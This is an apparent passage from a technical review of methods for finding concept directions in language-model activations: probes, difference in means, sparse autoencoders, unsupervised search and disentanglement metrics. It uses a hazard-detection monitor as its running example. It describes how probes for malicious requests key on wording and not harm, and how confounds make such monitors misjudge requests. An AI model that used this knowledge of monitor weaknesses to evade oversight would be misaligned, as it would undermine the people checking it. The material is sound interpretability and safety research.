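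The preference for native axes seems to come mostly from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the gap between native and random axes averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came late in training. Adam, the usual training algorithm, may be the cause. It scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates even though the model's predictions do not.

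## Finding an axis from labelled examples

Labels can specify the difference an axis should follow, which unlabelled data leave open. If requests are labelled hazardous or benign, for example, a difference in means or a probe can give a direction. Both methods return a direction for any two sets of examples, even if something other than the labelled concept separates them, so the choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice of method.

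### From examples to a direction

Finding an axis starts with two sets of texts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used true and false answers to the same questions to study truthfulness, and 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews to study sentiment. When a behaviour has no matched opposite, a common fallback is to subtract the average of the whole data set from the average of the examples that show the behaviour, as described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

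Each token has its own activation, so the researcher also has to choose a token position. The last token is the usual choice because only its activation can draw on the whole text. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, the last token's activation separated the labels better than the maximum over all tokens. They fixed the layer in advance, at about 44% of the network's depth. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead scanned every layer of four models to find where steering worked best. The best layer was between 11 and 16 of 32 in three of the models, and between 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

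Let μ₁ be the average activation of the examples with the concept and μ₀ the average of those without it. The difference in means is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.

This ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages. A probe takes the scatter into account. The most familiar kind, logistic regression, adjusts a direction w and a constant c until

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

is close to 1 for activations h with the concept and close to 0 for the others. Another kind has a direct formula:

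w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. With a small λ, the formula gives less weight to directions along which examples in the same group vary widely. With a very large λ, it returns the difference in means.

The difference in means and logistic regression sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more.

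Sadeghi and Becker varied λ in three models and found that the best value depends on whether the direction is used to read a concept or to steer the model. For reading, the best directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. At the same side effect on unrelated text, steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means.

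Suppose, for example, that a concept moves activations along (1, 0) and an unrelated nuisance factor moves them along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly because the nuisance factor cancels out. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. If the nuisance factor is equally common in examples with and without the concept, the difference in means is (1, 0), the concept's actual direction.

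Validation requires examples not used to make these choices. Raj split the data for each behaviour into three sets, one to build the vector, one to choose the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Over 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer to a two-way question by an average of 0.125 on the second set and 0.124 on the third. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same pairs with randomly swapped labels both produced almost no gain. But a test set from the same source as the training set contains the same accidental correlations, so a direction can pass this test and still correspond to the wrong concept.

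### When topic and use vary together

Suppose two coordinates describe each request: its topic, with high values for virology, and its use, with positive values for hazard. The true use axis is (0, 1). In a sample where most hazardous requests happen to concern viruses, the hazardous examples average (2.0, 0.5) and the benign ones average (0.5, −0.5). The difference in means is then

Δμ = (2.0, 0.5) − (0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 1.0).

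Its length is √3.25, or about 1.80, so its cosine with the use axis is 1.0/1.80 ≈ 0.55, an angle of 56 degrees. Scaled to length 1, it is v = (0.83, 0.55). The hazardous average projects to 1.94 and the benign average to 0.14, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 1.04. Now take a benign virology question at (2.0, −0.5). Its projection is

0.83 × 2.0 + 0.55 × (−0.5) ≈ 1.39,

which is above the threshold, so the axis misjudges the question as hazardous. It also makes the opposite error. A hazardous question about another topic, at (0.5, 0.5), projects to 0.69 and passes as benign.

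A probe may do better or worse on this sample, depending on the scatter within each group. If topic has variance 4 within each group and use has variance 0.25, the probe formula with λ near zero gives (1.5/4, 1.0/0.25) = (0.375, 4), which is almost exactly the use axis. If each group covers a narrow range of topics, so that topic has variance 0.25 and use has variance 1, the formula gives (6, 1). The cosine with the use axis is then only 0.16, because topic separates the groups in this sample more reliably than use does.

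Using matched pairs, whose members differ in only one concept, prevents the error. If every hazardous request has a benign partner on the same topic, the benign average becomes (2.0, −0.5), the difference becomes (0, 1), and the threshold becomes 0. The benign virology question then scores −0.5 and the hazardous question about another topic scores 0.5, so both are classified correctly.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used simple pairs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Matching examples this way can help a lot. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looked for intermediate values inside language models, minimal pairs scored 0.86 on Qwen2.5-7B, while the best ordinary probe scored 0.52 even with up to 45,249 distinct questions. Pairs also allow a check before any steering because,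 according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering along their average difference tends to be more reliable when the individual differences point in similar directions.

Pairs control only for what their two examples have in common. The two chef sentences still differ in a word, so part of the vector may reflect the word "happy" rather than happiness. The labels can also introduce a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures on a task with answers such as "entailment" and "contradiction". If most failures belong to one answer, the vector encodes a preference for an answer instead of better reasoning. One remedy is to balance the answers within both groups before subtracting.

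Probes for malicious requests show how serious such confounds can be. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on malicious requests from one collection and benign ones from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these harmless requests as benign. When GPT-4o also rephrased a selection of them, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how malicious requests are typically worded. Classifiers that only count words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

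The models may still have an axis for harm, since the training data never separated harm from wording. Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand the difference, because the models classified at least 96% of requests correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original collections, where counting words also works well, and left out the altered requests that could have shown whether the models understood harm or relied on vocabulary.

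### Projecting out a known confound

If matched pairs are unavailable but the confound is known, one can remove its direction from the vector. For a vector δ and a confound direction u of length 1, the corrected vector is

δ′ = δ − (δ · u)u.

In the example above, δ is (1.5, 1.0) and the topic direction is (1, 0), so the result is (0, 1.0), which is the use axis.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this with ten concepts. For each concept, it used one set of examples with natural topic proportions and one skewed set in which about 90% came from one group of topics. A vector centred on the overall average had a steering score of 0.565 with the natural set and 0.306 with the skewed set, where its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. Projecting out the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. A method that estimated the unwanted directions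 from the scatter, without topic labels, scored 0.543.

Projection discards wanted content when the two concepts' directions overlap. Suppose a model represents virology along (1, 0) and hazardous use along (0.6, 0.8). Removing the topic direction from the use direction leaves (0, 0.8), which has lost 36% of the squared length. For reading, nothing is lost, because the new direction still responds to use and no longer responds to topic. Steering is different, since

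(0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0).

Adding this vector raises hazardous use by 1 but also lowers virology by 0.6.

A poor estimate of the topic direction causes the same kind of loss. If every virology request in the sample is hazardous and every other request is benign, the topic difference and the use difference are the same vector, and projecting one out of the other leaves the zero vector. One way to avoid this is to estimate the topic direction from benign requests alone. In the earlier example, a benign virology request minus a benign request on another topic is (2.0, −0.5) − (0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 0), which has no use component.

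### Represented linearly but not readable linearly

When directions overlap, the vector that a model adds for a concept differs from the vector used to read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector. A concept can be read cleanly only if its probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other concepts, though the representation vectors may overlap heavily with one another. They also construct cases in which a concept's own representation and probe vectors are almost perpendicular.

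Some concepts have a representation vector but no working probe vector. The simplest case is the three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane, used earlier to illustrate superposition. A linear probe for the first concept would have to output zero on the second and third arrows. Those two arrows span the plane, so the probe could only be the zero vector, which also outputs zero on the first arrow. Yet the activation is an exact weighted sum of the three directions, and the ReLU can still recover a concept that appears alone.

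Garg and colleagues work out what this costs at scale. Suppose there are m possible concepts and at most k of them are present in any one input. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a number of dimensions proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough. If a linear probe must read every concept to within a small error ε, whichever k concepts are present, the number must grow at least as fast as

(k²/log k) log(m/k),

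and a number proportional to k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of concepts present therefore roughly doubles the requirement in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second. The square arises because up to k concepts can interfere with one reading, so each may contribute an error of only about ε/k. The overlap between random directions shrinks with the square root of the dimension, so making it k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. Adding a constant and a simple nonlinear function to each probe hardly changes the result.

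The theorem requires every concept to be readable in every combination, so a particular concept may still be easy to read in ordinary text. Even if a linear probe for acceptable use fails, the model may still represent acceptable use along a direction.

### Whether a steering vector is the only one

Even a carefully built vector may be one of many that steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is always so. Adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output score per unit change in each entry of the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

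J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same effect, to this approximation. The vectors n with this property form the null space of J. If the output depends on only the first two of three coordinates, for example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) steer identically.

The algebra is correct, but v and v + n differ only by n, which does not affect the output, so it doesn't follow that the model has a second, separate direction for the behaviour. It is also unclear whether J has a null space, or how large it would be. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, so it need not have one. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space's size from activations on 200 prompts. At three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, these varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions, and they treated the rest as null. But with one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary in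 at most 199 dimensions in any model. A direction in which activations rarely vary may also still have a strong effect when the model is steered along it. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the low-variance directions coincide with the null space of J.

If n is only approximately in the null space of J, so that Jn is small but not zero, v and v + n have similar but not identical effects. The later layers are also nonlinear, so the slopes change from prompt to prompt and the linear approximation gets worse as the push gets stronger.

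The paper's main experiment built a vector v for each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. It then compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it. It measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average trait scores divided by the spread of the scores. Values below 0.2 counted as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B.

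We would expect this result even if each trait had exactly one axis. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with any given axis, so adding a random direction to v leaves v's component along the trait axis almost unchanged. The experiment shows that random directions have little effect on the trait. Showing that a perpendicular vector is an alternative to v would require steering with that vector alone and getting the same effect.

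Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report a contrasting result in *SteerCheck*. They studied a vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B, and built 320 alternatives by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference. The more closely an alternative resembled the original vector, as measured by cosine, the larger its steering effect tended to be (rank correlation 0.94). Only four alternatives had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. This result is for one behaviour at one layer.

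Venkatesh and Kurapath's own output measurements also fit poorly with the null-space account. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the output scores 54% to 105% as far as steering with v had. That is a substantial change, even if the trait classifiers barely detected it. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that it was smaller than the change from replacing v with a random vector, with ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But replacing v removes one effect and adds another. If these two effects are perpendicular and equally large, the total change is √2 times either one, so the ratio would be 0.71 even if the added vector were as disruptive as v.

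Another experiment compared the difference in means with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d between their effects never exceeded about 0.25. This would be strong evidence that the axis is not unique if both vectors clearly changed the trait. The paper states that steering works reliably but gives no effect size against the unsteered model, and two vectors that barely change a trait will also have similar effects. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 makes this a real possibility, since partly opposed vectors should push the trait in opposite directions unless something else compensates. In a further test, d between v and v plus a perpendicular vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which complicates the claim that the vectors are equivalent. The paper attributes this to greater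 variance in the classifier scores, but d divides by their spread, so more variance would normally make it smaller.

There is better evidence that steering vectors are not unique, meaning that different directions can steer a concept about equally well. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction steered 0.99 to 1.11 times as strongly as the difference in means, when both were compared with the unsteered model at the same level of side effects. These directions may still work through a shared component. A simple model, in which only the component along the difference in means affects behaviour, correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept.

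## Finding an axis that nobody has named

A difference in means or a probe can only find an axis for a distinction that somebody has already labelled. A model may also separate its inputs in ways that nobody has thought to label, and what people call acceptable use may turn out to be several such distinctions. To look for them without labels, researchers have to assume something about concepts, such as that each one is active on few inputs or that it varies a lot. That assumption largely determines which axis they find.

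### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used method assumes that only a few concepts are active in any one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

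The function σ, often a ReLU, leaves most entries of z at zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, which researchers call features. In the original design, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Dictionaries can be very large. Shi and colleagues mention one for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that had 34 million features, about 12 million of which were in use.

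The penalty can erase subtle distinctions. Suppose the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and a concept is present at strength a. The best value of z minimizes (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a topic of strength 2 comes out as 1.8, while a difference in use of strength 0.15 comes out as zero. The reconstruction term has a similar bias, because it depends on the size of errors and not on their effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although changing that direction after the first token barely affected the output. A variant trained partly to preserve the model's output used two features there.

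A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself makes these finer distinctions. In a test that Shi and colleagues review, the data came from just two round clusters in 100 dimensions, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. So a feature that responds only to hazardous questions about a narrow topic, such as airborne viruses, could be a by-product of the SAE's training.

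Absorption is a bigger problem for entangled concepts. Let v be a virology direction and u a hazard direction, perpendicular and of length 1, and suppose that in some data set hazard occurs only in questions about viruses. Benign virus questions then have the activation v and hazardous ones have v + u. A faithful dictionary contains v and u, and activates both on a hazardous question, at a total strength of 2. Now consider a dictionary with these two features instead:

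- Feature A has strength (v − u) · h and adds v to the reconstruction.
- Feature B has strength u · h and adds v + u.

On a benign virus question, A has strength 1 and B has strength 0, so the reconstruction is v. On a hazardous one, A has strength 0 and B has strength 1, so the reconstruction is v + u. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total strength on the hazardous question is now only 1 (or √2, if every direction must have length 1), so the penalty favours the second dictionary. Feature A looks like a virology feature but has strength 0 on hazardous virology questions, which matter most. Feature B detects hazard correctly, but steering with it adds as much virology as hazard.

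Something similar happens in trained models. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words that begin with S did not respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word responded instead. Shi and colleagues report absorption rates of up to about 0.35 on this spelling task. In another comparison, an SAE design that trains small portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, in addition to the full dictionary, cut the rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Making the whole dictionary smaller does not solve the problem, because small dictionaries tend to merge correlated concepts into one feature.

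Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Those with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Agreement can be much higher for small dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite two dictionaries of 3,072 features each, where 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other.

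To find which features fail to reappear across runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE had a counterpart in the others, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. They did not reappear individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each run. As in the rotation problem, the data determine a subspace but not the axes within it. The effective dimension of this subspace is about 60% of that of the whole space, so knowing the subspace does little to narrow down an axis. One would expect a rare and subtle distinction to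 lie in this subspace.

### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues tried to make the axes identifiable by changing the data that the autoencoder reconstructs. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026), the input is the difference between the activations of two texts. Suppose that h = Ac, where c lists the strengths of all concepts and each column of A is one concept's direction. Then

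h′ − h = A(c′ − c) = A_V δ_V.

Here V is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, δ_V lists their changes, and A_V contains their directions. Concepts that stay the same cancel out, and nobody has to specify which ones changed. For example, descriptions of a pretty pink matte frame and an ugly grey metallic one differ in three concepts, but if both frames are round, shape cancels out.

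The encoder and decoder are both linear, apart from constants. If they only have to reconstruct the differences, the decoder's directions are A_V L, where L is an unknown invertible matrix. This is recovery up to a linear map. It determines the subspace in which the concepts vary, but it is too weak for steering one concept, because the k-th learned direction is

L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + … ,

a mixture that may include every concept in V. If the concepts are topic and use, and a learned direction is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, steering along it changes the topic by 0.6 for every 0.8 of change in use. Undoing the mixture requires L⁻¹, and estimating that requires pairs in which a single known concept changes, which the method was meant to avoid.

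Sparsity removes the ambiguity. The autoencoder must reconstruct the differences while keeping the average number of non-zero changes below a limit. A pair that differs only in topic needs one non-zero entry on the true axes but two on mixed axes, so mixed axes exceed the limit. Joshi and colleagues prove that the learned directions then match the true ones up to order and scale, under these assumptions:

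- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than dimensions.
- The changes span all the varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must between them change every other varying concept.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, which rules out two concepts that always change in a fixed ratio.

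The theorem also requires the right sparsity limit and the right number of learned directions. But it allows concepts to be correlated, and it can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts.

When topic and use are the only concepts, the fourth assumption requires some pairs that change only the topic and some that change only the use. The pairs that change only the use determine the steering direction for use. Without them, the direction (a, 1) fits the data as well as (0, 1) for any value of a, and steering along (a, 1) also changes the topic unless a is 0. Unlabelled data must therefore still contain the comparison that a researcher would otherwise construct by hand.

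Joshi and colleagues scored how closely each learned coordinate matched one concept, with 1 as a perfect match. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.58 for a large public SAE and 0.77 for a probe trained with labels. On more realistic text, the method's lead over the SAE shrank and the probe scored highest. For refusal, the method scored 0.62, the SAE 0.61 and the probe 0.90. For sycophancy, the method scored 0.71, the SAE 0.63 and the probe 1.00. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts can form a pair, but a large set of random pairs could easily vary in more concepts than the model has dimensions, and then the theorem no longer applies.

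### Axes that vary most between answers

Another method needs much less compute and uses the randomness in a model's answers. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) sampled 30 answers to a single prompt and averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer's tokens. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these averages, which finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on, and they kept the first two directions as axes. To label an axis, they steered the model both ways along it and had a Llama model describe the difference between the two texts in one word.

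To test these axes, eight people listed the stylistic controls they wanted for each of 20 prompts. An axis matched a request if the text embeddings of its label and the request were similar enough, with a threshold that allowed "sarcasm" to match "snarkiness". For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a request. The axes covered 43.6% of each person's requests on average, close to the maximum of about 51.7% for two axes per prompt. With PCA on embeddings of the answers' text, without the model's activations, only 38.4% of the axes matched a request, and they mostly reflected differences in length and vocabulary.

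On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the method's precision was only 35.3%, below the text-only baseline. The leading axes mixed style with formatting and sentence structure, which Mallavarapu and Gu call structural entanglement. They suggest that stylistic differences may lie along the lower-variance axes that their method discards. If so, style and structure could still be separable in DeepSeek, and the failure would come from ranking axes by variance.

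This method is poorly suited to finding an axis for acceptable use. Mallavarapu and Gu did not test it on safety concepts. All 30 answers respond to the same request, so the intended use doesn't vary. If the request is borderline, some answers may be refusals, and the leading axis would then probably separate refusals from the other answers. Pooling answers to many requests would let the intended use vary, but topic, length and style would probably vary more.

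### Whichever feature is most prominent

An older method looked for a concept by its logic. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which aims to find what a model represents as true. It answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", and records the activation for each version. It then normalizes the two groups separately, to remove the difference between the words themselves. Finally, it trains a probe to assign the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimizing

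[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, we can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the loss is as low as it can be.

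The proof leaves open whether a linear probe would find such a property in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and a clustering method picked up the added word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search in many of its runs. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted that. The reviews' sentiment was still visible in the activations, but less prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that normalization removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge either.

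An unsupervised search for an axis of acceptable use would face the same difficulty. One could ask the model "Is this request acceptable?" and search for an axis that gives consistent answers, but an axis that tracks alarming vocabulary or the mention of a virus would satisfy the loss equally well. So would one that tracks the opinion of an overcautious character, if the model represents such a character. A subtle axis becomes the most prominent only if the data hold everything more prominent constant. If the requests in each pair share a topic and wording but differ in use, PCA on the differences between their representations could find the use axis even without labels for which request is hazardous. But somebody has to define the distinction before building such pairs.

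In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026), Altabaa and Lafferty changed the training objective instead. They used algorithmic problems that a model could solve by several strategies, and added a variable, sampled before the model answers, that was meant to determine the strategy. Standard training left the variable unused, because the model could already produce the same mix of answers without it. Their objective gave more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict, since strategies often diverge at these tokens. The variable then aligned with the true strategies, although training never used strategy labels. A probe could already read the strategies from the original model's activations, so training exposed a distinction that the model already represented. The same objective might not expose acceptable use, because the hard-to-predict tokens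 in answers to borderline requests may reflect whether the model refuses, or just how the answer begins.

### If the concept is not a line

All these methods look for axes that keep their meaning throughout activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000 to 32,000 overlapping regions and described an activation in region k as

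h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

Here μₖ is the region's centre, and the ten columns of Wₖ span the directions in which activations vary around it. One region covered film and television genres. Another was centred on the word "National", and directions within it separated sports leagues from political committees.

The rotation problem also occurs within each region, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the ten-dimensional subspace as a whole rather than its individual axes. Broad concepts also span several regions. According to a language model's judgments, 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

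In a test of changing the continent that Gemma associates with a place, interventions using the regions scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for SAE features and 84.2% for the leading supervised method. The regions came from unlabelled data, but choosing which centres and directions to use relied on labels. The centres alone were enough for continents, but in a multiple-choice task that depended on an answer's position, removing the local directions lowered the score from 80% to 39%. For steering, moving an activation towards a centre usually worked better than adding an SAE feature, although prompting worked better still. A centre has a typical topic as well as a typical use, so moving towards it is likely to change both.

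If acceptable use has this local structure, a single global axis may miss it. Suppose hazard moves activations along (1, 0) in the virology region and along (0, 1) in the computer security region. The average direction is (0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. If the two local directions were opposite, their average would be zero, even if each one perfectly separated hazardous from benign questions in its own region. A monitor would then need a separate axis for each region and a reliable way to tell which region a request belongs to.

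### Giving an axis a name

To work out what an axis represents, people usually start by reading the texts with the highest values on it. These top examples can look meaningful for almost any direction. In an experiment on the language model BERT that Shi and colleagues review, people found a common pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for individual units and in 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The pattern can also depend on the texts searched. One unit got three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of texts. Top examples also don't show where a feature fails to activate. In the absorption example, those for feature A would all concern viruses, so reading them would not reveal that the feature is inactive on hazardous questions.

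With millions of features, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. They score each description by testing whether a model can use it to predict which texts activate the feature. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 on such a test, but SAEs with part of the network frozen at its random starting values, or with directions kept close to those values, scored 0.87. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own concepts. Descriptions do contain some information about reliability, though. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-5 used descriptions alone to tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones.

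Human raters can check a label, but the result depends on what they are asked. Mallavarapu and Gu showed raters pairs of texts from the two ends of an axis, and the raters judged the automatic label mostly or highly accurate in 75.6% of ratings. Raters who see a label may agree with it even if another would fit better. The labelling model also had instructions to name one stylistic difference in a single word, so an axis that mainly changed length could still be labelled "formality". Ratings fell within one point of each other 90.9% of the time, but much of that agreement would happen by chance, because about three-quarters of ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

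People could also invent a new word for a distinction that existing words don't capture. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes adding a word to a model's vocabulary, using it in ordinary prompts, and training only its embedding, so the model's behaviour doesn't change when the word is absent. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained each of seven words on examples of one kind of answer, such as short or flattering ones. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

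They then asked Gemma what the words meant. To check its answers, they replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. Longer descriptions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, while Gemma's first synonym closed only 25%. Some explanations worked although they made little sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asking for a "detailed" answer made answers slightly shorter, even though "detailed" seems a good synonym for a word that produces long answers.

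A label may also reflect how training started. One new word, whose embedding began as a copy of the one for "single", made Gemma use "like" very often. Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for it, but none of them closed more than 5% of the gap. These synonyms probably describe the starting embedding more than what training changed.

A new word can still capture a distinction that people can't easily describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained one to mean answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns higher probability. Prompts containing the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples instead. But 63% of the answers were also short. When the prompt also asked for numbers, only 4% were short, and the success rate fell to 24%. Brevity may therefore be much of what the word came to mean. A word trained on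 examples of acceptable use could similarly come to mean "mildly worded". Testing it on alarming but harmless requests, such as the scene from a pandemic thriller, would help show whether it had.

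## Testing whether the axes separate the concepts

A test of whether an axis separates one concept from others has to measure the others too. Most tests measure only one concept, so a feature that responds equally to scientific subjects and praise can pass as a science feature. *From Isolation to Entanglement* is the most direct attempt to fix this. Aaron Mueller and colleagues labelled every sentence for several concepts, then checked what each feature responds to and what it changes.

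### Sentences with four known concepts

The team wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

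The team then raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training sentences in steps from 0 to 1. All the concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that had learned a mixture of science and positive sentiment would score worse there.

The team trained probes and SAEs on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with one probe for each value of each concept. The SAE types were the original ReLU design, TopK, sparse shift autoencoders (which learn from differences between texts), and SpADE (which can pick out concepts that no flat boundary separates). Because the language models' weights stayed fixed, the experiment tests whether a method can recover separate axes from skewed examples, not how skewed pretraining data would entangle the concepts inside a model.

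### Scoring what the features read

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) finds the feature that correlates most strongly with each concept and averages these best correlations:

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(fᵢ, zⱼ)|.

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, zⱼ is the value of concept j, and n is the number of concepts. Suppose topic t and use u are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If the features are t and u themselves, the MCC is 1. If the features are t + u and t − u, the correlation between each feature and each concept has absolute value 1/√2, so the MCC is about 0.71.

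Two other scores take all the features into account. A classifier learns to predict each concept from the features, and Rᵢⱼ is feature i's share in predicting concept j, so the shares for one concept add up to 1. For disentanglement, rescale feature i's shares so that they add up to 1 across the concepts, and call the results pᵢⱼ. The scores are

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ (disentanglement of feature i),

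Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ (completeness of concept j).

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts in the first formula and the number of features in the second, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. Disentanglement is 1 when a feature helps to predict only one concept. Completeness is 1 when only one feature helps to predict a concept. Here is a case with four features and two concepts:

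| Feature | Share in predicting topic | Share in predicting use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | 0 | ½ |

Every feature has a disentanglement of 1, but each concept has a completeness of ½ because two features contribute to it. If all four features contributed equally to both concepts, every score would be 0.

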